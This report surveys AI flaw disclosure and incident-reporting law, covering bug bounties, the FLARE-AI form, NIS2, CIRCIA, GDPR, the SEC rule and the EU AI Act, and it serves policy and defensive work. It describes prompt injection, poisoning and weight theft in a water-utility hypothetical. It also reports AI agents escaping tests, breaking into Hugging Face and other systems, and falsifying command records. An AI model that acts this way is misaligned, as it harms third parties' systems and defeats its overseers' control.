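| Unauthorised actions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers date from August 2025 or earlier, and they are small because most policies don't mention these flaws. But vendors clearly prefer flaws they can describe as ordinary security problems, such as one customer reading another's data.

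Whether a disclosure policy covers a prompt injection often depends on the outcome. Under one policy, a flaw qualifies only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data. An injection that makes the utility's assistant open a false work order would qualify, but one that makes it write something silly would not. This rule is sensible for deciding which reports to pay for, but less useful for warning others, because an injection that produces silly text in one product may cause another to transfer money.

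Vendors that exclude jailbreaks from bug bounties often argue that jailbreaks are expected behaviour or that nobody can fix them. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may not be feasible to prevent fully. OpenAI said model safety issues were unsuitable for a bug bounty because they "cannot be fixed directly", and offered a separate channel without rewards. Anthropic disagreed and set up a bounty for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request.

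A disclosure policy that doesn't mention AI can still cover AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had no rule about AI flaws but patched a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code on the user's computer. Of the 33 bug bounty programs that published prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine usually paid more and four paid less.

### Does AI need its own disclosure system?

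Bieringer and colleagues think that attempts to adapt existing processes are "doomed to fail". They argue that almost any model is vulnerable to the known types of attack, so there is little point in recording each new case. They would rather collect evidence of which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, with enough detail about the model, its data and its use to identify other systems at risk.

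A company may refuse to hand over its model or data, so Bieringer and colleagues suggest finding the flaw's underlying cause and demonstrating it on a different, public model. An independent organisation would check that the demonstration is faithful and keep the company's name confidential. They admit that investigators may be unable to identify the cause, in which case the demonstration could mislead people. For flaws that nobody can fix, they propose that organisations collect harmful inputs in "disclosure datasets" and share them in batches. Each batch would give developers new material for training and testing, and time to restrict access.

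CERT/CC takes a milder view. It first listed disclosure problems for internet-connected devices, then concluded that many of them are common to new networked systems, including AI. The GitLab case also suggests that "doomed to fail" is too strong, at least for flaws in applications. Bieringer and colleagues are more convincing about flaws in the weights, where there may be no version number or patch.

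*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) called for a specialised disclosure process that would cover more than security. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) took up this broader idea and addressed disclosure by people outside the developer. FLARE-AI, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, turns some of these ideas into a working report form. It accepts any flaw in an AI system, whether or not the flaw has caused harm or involves an attacker.

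The study compared 12 existing reporting systems and drew on consultations with 49 experts, mostly from North America and Europe. The systems' forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Researchers wanted short forms, but developers wanted details such as whether the reporter had used a model through its website, its programming interface or another company's product.

FLARE-AI compromises by requiring only six fields and offering up to 30. Reporters first say whether harm has happened, whether someone could exploit the flaw deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which they must report elsewhere because possessing it can be a crime. The rest of the form depends on these answers.

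| Part of the report | Contents |
|---|---|
| Core | An identifier for the reporter (who can remain anonymous), the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time |
| Reproduction | Steps to follow, statistical results, supporting files and a session number that helps the developer find its logs |
| Context | Location, people affected and any policy the flaw may violate |
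| Publication | Whether the flaw is already public, or when the reporter plans to publish it |

Of the 12 existing forms, only CERT/CC's and Google's included a question about plans to publish, although recipients said this information was critical for deciding which reports to handle first. FLARE-AI produces a machine-readable file, suggests recipients and can send the report to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. Bieringer and colleagues want a central organisation to collect and check evidence, whereas FLARE-AI stores nothing by default and leaves checking to the recipients. This makes FLARE-AI easier to launch, but developers can ignore its reports as easily as they can ignore emails.

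Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found before. They complained about unclear terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and its developers made changes. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Legal protection for researchers

Testing someone else's AI system can break its terms of use and possibly the law. Many disclosure policies therefore include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the policy. In Piao and colleagues' study, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had one, compared with 18% of the rest.

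Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher who has the builder's permission to attack the utility's assistant may still be violating the model vendor's terms. The rules can also be vague. One policy prohibits anything that "could potentially harm our LLM systems", which a cautious researcher might take to include most prompt injections. US copyright law has exemptions for some security research, but Longpre and colleagues describe them as limited. Cohen and Sherrets call for stronger legal protection for independent AI researchers in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. Both contributed to the 2025 paper, and their company, HackerOne, runs bug bounties, so it would gain from more researchers being willing to take part.

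### Publishing a flaw that nobody can fully fix

A vendor has a reasonable argument for not disclosing a flaw it cannot fix. When a software company publishes a flaw, customers have a patch they can install before attackers work out how to exploit it. But the published text of a prompt injection may already be a working attack that anyone can copy.

But silence mainly protects the vendor. Other companies' customers remain exposed to anyone who finds the same attack, and many people are looking. Longpre and colleagues note that many jailbreaks already appear on social media. Other vendors may also be able to block an attack without fixing the underlying weakness. OpenAI and Google both did this by changing their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues' extraction attack. If the utility were warned about injected work orders, it could require an employee's approval even if its vendor had no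 fix.

The best compromise is probably to warn every vendor likely to have the flaw, then publish how it works and the available countermeasures on a fixed date, but leave out the exact text of the attack. Without a date, a flaw that nobody can fix might stay secret indefinitely. Once attackers are using the flaw, the vendor may have less choice about informing the authorities, for example under the EU Cyber Resilience Act.

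Withholding the text delays attackers less than withholding code does, because a competent attacker can often write a new version from a description. Warning more vendors also makes a leak more likely, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. They cite research showing that disclosure greatly speeds up software companies' patches. That research is encouraging for products like GitLab, but it offers little evidence about flaws that have no patch.

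## When do general cybersecurity laws require a report?

Laws that don't mention AI may require the victim of an attack on an AI system to tell the authorities. Whether they do usually depends on what kind of organisation the victim is and what it lost. For example, Community Bank's parent company disclosed that it had lost customer data to an AI application. It did so under a US rule that applies to any serious cybersecurity incident at a listed company.

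| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including water, energy, health and cloud computing | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, notification within 72 hours, final report one month after the notification | The national incident response team (CSIRT) or regulator |
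| Cyber Resilience Act (EU), reporting since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, notification within 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or one month after the notification of an incident | The national CSIRT and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
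| General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (EU) | Organisations that decide why and how to use personal data | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (US) | Most US companies with publicly traded shares | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material | Four business days after that judgement | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in a public filing |
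| CIRCIA (US), not yet in force | Critical infrastructure organisations, as a final rule will define them | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after the organisation reasonably believes the incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA |

NIS2 is a directive, so a company's actual duty comes from national law and can differ in detail between countries.

Some countries require reports much sooner. Since 2022, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required organizations to report incidents within six hours of noticing them, and its list of reportable incidents includes attacks on AI and machine-learning systems. China gives operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report the more serious incidents.

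### CIRCIA's statute, proposed rule and final rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022, but companies don't have to follow it yet because its duties begin only on dates that CISA sets in a final rule. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, sets the 72-hour and 24-hour reporting deadlines and some minimum conditions for a reportable incident, but leaves CISA to define which organisations must report.

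Most commentators describe requirements from a proposal, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024). It would require an organisation in a critical infrastructure sector to report if it exceeded the small-business limit for its industry or met one of 16 other criteria. Water systems would qualify if they served more than 3,300 people. A technology company of any size would qualify if it knowingly supplied software or services to the federal government, which would include many AI developers. CISA estimates that the proposal would apply to about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, 2026).

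CISA missed a statutory deadline for the final rule in October 2025 and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and its final provisions and effective date were unknown. Many commenters had asked CISA for a narrower scope, so the final rule may exclude some organisations that the proposal covered. National Law Review (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date, but presents terms from the 2024 proposal as though they were final.

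For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Other organisations can report voluntarily.

### Does an injected agent count?

NIS2, the SEC rule and CIRCIA all define an incident by harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data, and NIS2 adds authenticity. The method of attack rarely matters. CISA's proposed rule under CIRCIA doesn't mention prompt injection, but an incident caused by it could still qualify. CISA explains that limiting reports to a list of known methods would prevent it from learning about new ones.

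If a hostile email makes the water utility's assistant send suppliers' correspondence to a stranger, the utility has lost confidentiality under all three definitions, even though the assistant used its own valid account. A false work order is a reasonably clear loss of integrity, because CISA uses a NIST definition that includes guarding against improper changes to information.

The harder question is whether the harm is big enough. Under CISA's proposal, any one of four results would make an incident reportable:

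- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations
- a disruption of the organisation's ability to operate or deliver its services
- unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider, another outside provider or the supply chain

A false work order that sent a crew to a working pump once would almost certainly not require a report. One that led a crew to mishandle a treatment chemical might, since CISA's examples include an incident that noticeably increases the chance of releasing a hazardous material used in water purification. CISA doesn't expect reports of blocked phishing attempts, and the same should apply to an injection that a filter blocks.

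An assistant can also leak data without an attacker. GDPR includes accidental disclosure, and the SEC noted when it adopted its rule that accidental exposure of customer data can be a cybersecurity incident. CIRCIA covers only events that happen "without lawful authority". If the cause of a sufficiently serious leak were uncertain, the utility would have to report it if it reasonably believed that someone had acted unlawfully, but not if it knew that nobody had. This distinction may be hard to apply to agents, because investigators can't always tell whether an injected instruction or the model's own error caused an action.

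### Poisoned models and copied weights

If an intruder breaks into the vendor's servers and alters the weights, the poisoning is a loss of integrity because information was improperly changed. The classification is less clear if an attacker publishes 250 poisoned web pages and the vendor's software collects them, since nobody broke in and the vendor trained the weights itself. A regulator could still find a loss of integrity based on the result, as NIST does in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, but the legal definitions don't make clear whether it should.

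A backdoor may also do nothing for years. The US Code's definition of a cyber incident excludes events that threaten a system without jeopardising it, and CISA interprets the statute as requiring a real impact. Under NIS2, an incident can be significant if it is merely capable of causing severe disruption, though it must already have compromised the system or its data. A utility that found a dormant backdoor would therefore have a stronger reason to report it in the EU than in the US.

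CISA's proposal is stricter about attacks that arrive through a supplier. An organisation would have to report unauthorised access through a supply-chain compromise even if it suffered little damage, because small effects at many organisations can add up to a national problem. For example, a water utility that installed the LiteLLM malware and lost credentials would have to report, even if the water supply continued normally. A backdoored model from a vendor would be reportable on this ground only if it led to unauthorised access.

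Copied weights are a clear loss of confidentiality if an intruder takes the file. CISA would typically treat a meaningful theft of data as substantial. The vendor would therefore probably have to report the theft if it were one of the organisations that CIRCIA's final rule covers, but other laws might not require anything:

- The SEC rule doesn't apply to a privately held developer with no duty to file Form 8-K.
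- NIS2 doesn't list AI developers as a separate category. The vendor may still count as a cloud provider, and under Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 the theft of a cloud provider's trade secrets is a significant incident. Secret weights would normally be trade secrets, but whether a hosted model is a cloud service needs interpretation.
- GDPR applies only if the weights contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in December 2024 that this has to be decided case by case. The memorised passages that Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT show why a developer can't assume that its weights contain none.

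Whether distillation must be reported is less clear. When fraudulent accounts collected millions of Claude's answers, Anthropic's servers were working as they normally do for customers. CISA's proposed definition of a "cybersecurity threat" excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service, which suggests that ordinary overuse wouldn't be reportable. A campaign with thousands of fraudulent accounts goes well beyond ordinary overuse, but CISA's definition of an incident doesn't directly address whether this would count as one.

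These laws mostly require the victim to report, which leaves a gap when the intruder is an AI agent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so any duty to report that breach under CIRCIA would have fallen on Hugging Face. OpenAI might have had to report its agents' takeover of its own internal system. The deadlines also depend on the victim knowing about the breach. The two organisations that Anthropic contacted on 27 July hadn't noticed Claude's intrusions, so no deadline based on awareness could have started for them before then.

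### When does the Cyber Resilience Act apply to an AI product?

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which means hardware, software and components that companies supply commercially in the EU. It also covers a product's "remote data processing", which is processing on a distant server that the product needs for one of its functions, using software that the manufacturer designed or took responsibility for.

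A phone app that sends questions to its maker's own model would therefore normally fall under the Act, along with the server software behind it. A chatbot that people use only through a website normally would not, because it is a service rather than a product, but NIS2 may apply to it instead. Many AI products fall between these examples. If a small company sells the utility a maintenance program that uses a language model rented from a large developer, the program is a product. The model probably isn't part of that product, because the small company neither designed the model nor controls its development.

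Downloadable model weights may not count as software under the Act, because it defines software as computer code and a model file may contain only numbers. A package that includes the code for running the model is easier to treat as software. Models shared freely outside any commercial activity are generally exempt.

Manufacturers have to report a vulnerability once they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. Good-faith demonstrations by researchers don't count, so on the public evidence, a flaw like EchoLeak wouldn't have triggered this duty. The reporting duties also apply to products that were on the market before September 2026, although most of the Act's other requirements begin in December 2027.

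The Act's reporting rules are hard to apply to prompt injection. Most language models are susceptible to it, and a susceptibility can count as a vulnerability under the Act. It is unclear whether a manufacturer should report each new wording that attackers use or treat them all as one known weakness. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. A filter might count as such a measure, but if the manufacturer has none, the 14-day period never starts.

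### The water utility's deadlines

Suppose the utility operates in the EU and the US, is listed in New York and files Form 8-K. On Wednesday at 14:00, its security team discovers that the assistant has sent correspondence containing personal data to an outsider. The team immediately recognises that the leak is significant under NIS2 and could put people at risk. On Friday, the company concludes that the leak is material. There are no public holidays.

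| Deadline | Report | When the clock started |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 14:00 | NIS2 early warning | Wednesday, 14:00, on learning of the significant incident |
| Saturday, 14:00 | NIS2 notification | The same moment |
| Saturday, 14:00 | GDPR notification | Wednesday, 14:00, on learning of the breach of personal data |
| Saturday, 14:00 | CIRCIA report, if the law were in force and the incident were substantial | Wednesday, 14:00, on forming a reasonable belief |
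| The following Thursday | Form 8-K | Friday, on judging the incident material |
| One month after the NIS2 notification | NIS2 final report | When the utility submits the notification |

The 72-hour deadlines include weekends, but the SEC counts only business days. Monday is the first business day after Friday's decision, and Thursday is the fourth. The utility has to submit the filing by 17:30 Eastern time on Thursday for it to carry that day's date.

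The clocks start at different moments because the reports have different purposes. CISA wants early reports so that it can warn other organisations before they become victims. Its clock would start at a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, because the cause may still be unknown. The SEC rule is for investors, who need to hear only about incidents that matter to their decisions. A company must decide whether an incident meets that test without unreasonable delay after discovering it, so it can't put off the decision to gain time.

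Real discoveries are rarely this clear-cut. On Wednesday the utility might know only that the assistant sent some unusual emails. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidance, an organisation becomes aware of a breach when it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. If the team opened the emails and found personal data at 10:00 on Thursday, the GDPR deadline would move to 10:00 on Sunday. The utility should record when it learned each fact, because a regulator may later ask why it counted the deadline from that time.

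The utility has no duty to report under the Cyber Resilience Act because it isn't the manufacturer of its assistant, but its vendor might have one. If the utility gave the vendor reliable evidence at 10:00 on Thursday that attackers had exploited a flaw in a program the Act covers, the vendor's early warning would be due at 10:00 on Friday and its fuller notification at 10:00 on Sunday.

Slightly different facts could sharply reduce the number of reports. If the correspondence contained only pump specifications, GDPR wouldn't apply. If the leak were too small to be significant or material, the utility might not have to tell anyone.

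### Attempts to merge overlapping reports

Three reports due at the same hour would take time the utility's security team needs to contain the incident. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, for reports under NIS2, GDPR and several other EU laws. It also proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limiting GDPR reports to breaches that put people at high risk. The deadlines above predate any such change.

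In the US, CISA has proposed letting one report count for two agencies. An organisation could skip the CIRCIA report if it had to give another federal agency substantially similar information, early enough for that agency to pass it on by CISA's deadline. The two agencies would also need a formal agreement and a way of sharing reports. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements.

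A single entry point would reduce repeated data entry, but the utility would still have to decide separately whether the leak was significant, put people at risk or mattered to investors. The US exception might not help, because it applies only to reports to federal agencies, which excludes the European notifications. A Form 8-K due on the following Thursday would reach the SEC five days after CISA's deadline.

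## What do AI laws require to be reported?

Cybersecurity laws mostly require the victim of an attack to report it, while AI laws put the duty on the company that developed the AI. The EU and California already have such laws, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027. No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have escaped from a test, according to Fischer and Presta.

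These laws mostly define a reportable incident as one that has already caused harm. AI agents have broken into several organisations without any known injuries, so it is often unclear whether their developers had to report the break-ins.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, in medical devices and as safety components in water or electricity supply. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever people use them for.

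Both duties apply to a "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms, in the wording given by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. There are four:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
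- serious harm to property or the environment

The decisive words are "leads to". Unlike NIS2, the AI Act requires the harm to have occurred.

The European Commission's *Article 73*, which includes the 2026 amendments, sets the reporting deadlines. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" of EU law. The report goes to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

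The provider must then investigate. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule could conflict with a quick repair. Revoking an agent's credentials would probably be safe, but wiping its memory could destroy the evidence.

Article 73 also has exceptions. Some providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, such as NIS2, according to Latham & Watkins, a law firm. For many high-risk systems, Article 73 requires these providers to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices.

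Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed most of the related rules. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these will apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in general and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. They include requirements to keep logs, without which a provider may be unable to tell whether its system caused an incident. Providers will probably file few reports under Article 73 before these rules apply.

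The hypothetical water utility's assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, because it arranges repairs and has no safety function. A system that decided when to shut down a pump to prevent a flood would probably be high-risk. Even with that system, an incident that stopped one pump for an afternoon wouldn't count as a disruption of critical infrastructure under the Act, because staff could restart the pump.

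### How far does the draft guidance go?

The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. The guidance isn't law and doesn't cover Article 55. Under the draft, harm can count as a serious incident even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. Latham & Watkins give the example of an incorrect medical analysis that hurts a patient only after a doctor acts on it. By the same reasoning, a false work order could cause a serious incident even if a human crew carried it out.

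The draft is less helpful when several AI systems contribute to an incident. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that it assumes a single system and a single failure. Suppose the utility's maintenance assistant and scheduling agent were high-risk systems from different vendors. If the assistant passed on a false order and the scheduling agent sent away the only crew able to respond to a real emergency, each vendor could reasonably blame the other's product. The guidance could address this by requiring both vendors to report.

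### Powerful models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause harm across the EU. Their providers must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to the text quoted by Mishcon de Reya. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

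The duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act doesn't say how many days "without undue delay" allows, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does. The Code is voluntary, and providers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign.

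Commitment 9 of that chapter sets deadlines for an initial report, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The table compares these deadlines with those in Article 73.

| What happened | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of model weights | No separate category | 5 days |
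| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement | 15 days |

The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It submits a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

The second row matters most for AI security. The Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, but the Code gives them their own deadline. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models also count them as serious incidents, though Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines aren't binding. Under the Code, a signatory would have five days to report the theft of its model weights, while a company that hadn't signed could argue that the Act didn't require a report until the theft caused one of the four harms.

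Signatories also recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, compares this to the GDPR, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but questions whether the principle will hold in practice.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

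The law covers four types of incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

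A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

If an intruder copied the weights of the utility's rented model, the vendor wouldn't have to report the theft under SB 53 unless it led to a death or injury. A warning would then come too late for many of the people it could have helped. Anthropic's proposed framework would close this gap by making unauthorised copying itself a critical safety incident.

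New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta. In New York, large developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and risk penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline will make little difference if few incidents meet the definition, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met it yet.

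The attack on Hugging Face fits this pattern. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or suffered a known injury. The fourth type of incident, deception, is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. Some agents did falsify parts of their command records in a test designed to measure hacking ability, not deception. But the cases Wijk and colleagues saw were all small, and a regulator would struggle to show that they materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

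### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach in the EU?

The answer depends on whether the AI Act covers a model during testing and whether the breach was a serious incident.

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test, and at least one of the models was unreleased. Lawyers therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover the test, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market.

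The Commission takes a broader view. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The Commission also told Soares that providers must assess and reduce risk from a model's main training run until its retirement.

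There are three arguments for the Commission's position:

- The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI didn't intend to test its agents on Hugging Face, but that is where they ended up.
- The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, depending on the case. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes, but models with systemic risk can't benefit from it. This helps less than it seems to, because the passage concerns models that a company has built into a system and put into service. A security test may not qualify.
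- The exclusion would be harder to claim for any model in the test that OpenAI was already selling in the EU.

Four members of the European Parliament, including the AI Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, disagree and say the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. Benifei thinks the AI Office has strong powers over models on the market, so he mainly objects to the gap before release. Sergey Lagodinsky, another member who negotiated the Act, told MLex that deciding each case separately "is not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, thinks courts and regulators shouldn't read the exclusion as a "regulatory black hole" for agents that leave a test.

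Even if the Act applies, the breach is hard to fit into its definition of a serious incident. Nothing suggests that anyone was injured or that critical infrastructure stopped working. If the agents took personal information, a regulator might find that the breach infringed fundamental rights, but under the draft guidance on Article 73, such an infringement should count only if it has a large-scale effect. The cost of cleaning up the breach might count as harm to property, but the harm would have to be serious.

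Legal experts disagree about whether the breach was reportable. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was, but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article but think the breach arguably fell outside the definition because it caused none of the four listed harms.

The duty to report is clearer under the Code than under the Act. OpenAI signed the Code, and an attack that ran code on another company's machines can reasonably be called a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July 2026, so its initial report would have been due by 25 July. It briefed the Commission before announcing the connection on 21 July, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). If that briefing contained what the Code requires, OpenAI met the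 deadline. But it was keeping a commitment it had made by signing the Code, so the briefing doesn't establish that the Act would have required the same of a company that hadn't signed.

### The AI Office's questions

OpenAI has reported some incidents and not others. Regnier confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a serious-incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis can't find any of the four harms in that case either (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). He suggests that OpenAI would have looked bad insisting on a narrow definition just after admitting that it needed to disclose more.

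By contrast, Soares writes that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May. OpenAI's models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. The Commission's position suggests that it interprets the reporting duty more broadly than the list of harms seems to allow, though no court has tested that interpretation.

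The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq. It asked the developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring, and separately asked more than 30 companies about training data and copyright. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers can be fined. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

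In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

The Commission followed up on 6 November with more specific questions to both companies. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She described requests for information as the usual first step and a formal investigation as a possible later step, so Euronews may have used "investigating" loosely.

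In its new questions, the Commission asks how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also asks about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As of 24 November, it was still gathering information. In an open letter, three civil-society groups urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market.

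### Announcements in Australia and the United States

Two governments have promised or demanded more reporting without yet creating an enforceable duty.

*Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Australia's government backed 18 recommendations on AI safety in November 2026, after the OpenAI incident there. The recommendations cover issues including incident reporting and developers' accountability. Government backing doesn't oblige companies to follow them, so their effect will depend on the legislation or other binding rules that follow.

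In the US, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared in October that reporting and fixing AI security incidents is a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays the news from Axios via Anadolu Agency, adds that the report specifies no compliance monitoring or penalties. The task force's statement is not a statute like SB 53, though it can put pressure on companies that want good relations with the government.

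UA.News also reports that Anthropic told the State Department that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised. The model had acted on a real government website but caused none of the harms listed in SB 53 or the AI Act.

### Should a breach without injury be reportable?

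A definition based on harm can miss cases like the visa applications. If an agent gets out of a test, the developer's controls have failed, even if the agent does nothing serious. The same failure might happen next time with a more capable model or a more important target. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that investigators can learn from near misses like this, in which harm was possible but didn't happen.

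The alert of 5 July is a stronger example. It came days before the Hugging Face attack and led OpenAI to discover that agents had taken over one of its internal systems. A regulator who knew about this could have asked whether the repairs were good enough before OpenAI resumed its tests. But nobody outside OpenAI had been hurt, and none of the definitions based on harm would clearly have required a report.

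The AI Act does not mention near misses, but, as Hennis points out, the Code of Practice requires signatories to reassess their safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. The reporting deadlines apply only to serious incidents, so a near miss can lead to an internal review without the AI Office hearing about it at the time.

There are good reasons to keep a high threshold. An AI system that reads email may encounter hostile instructions every day, and most attempts will fail. If every failed attempt had to be reported as a near miss, regulators would receive far more reports than they could read. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the draft guidance sets a high bar for infringements of fundamental rights to prevent an excessive number of reports. The AI Office has around 125 staff, and both Benifei and the researcher Harshvardhan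 Pandit think it already needs more.

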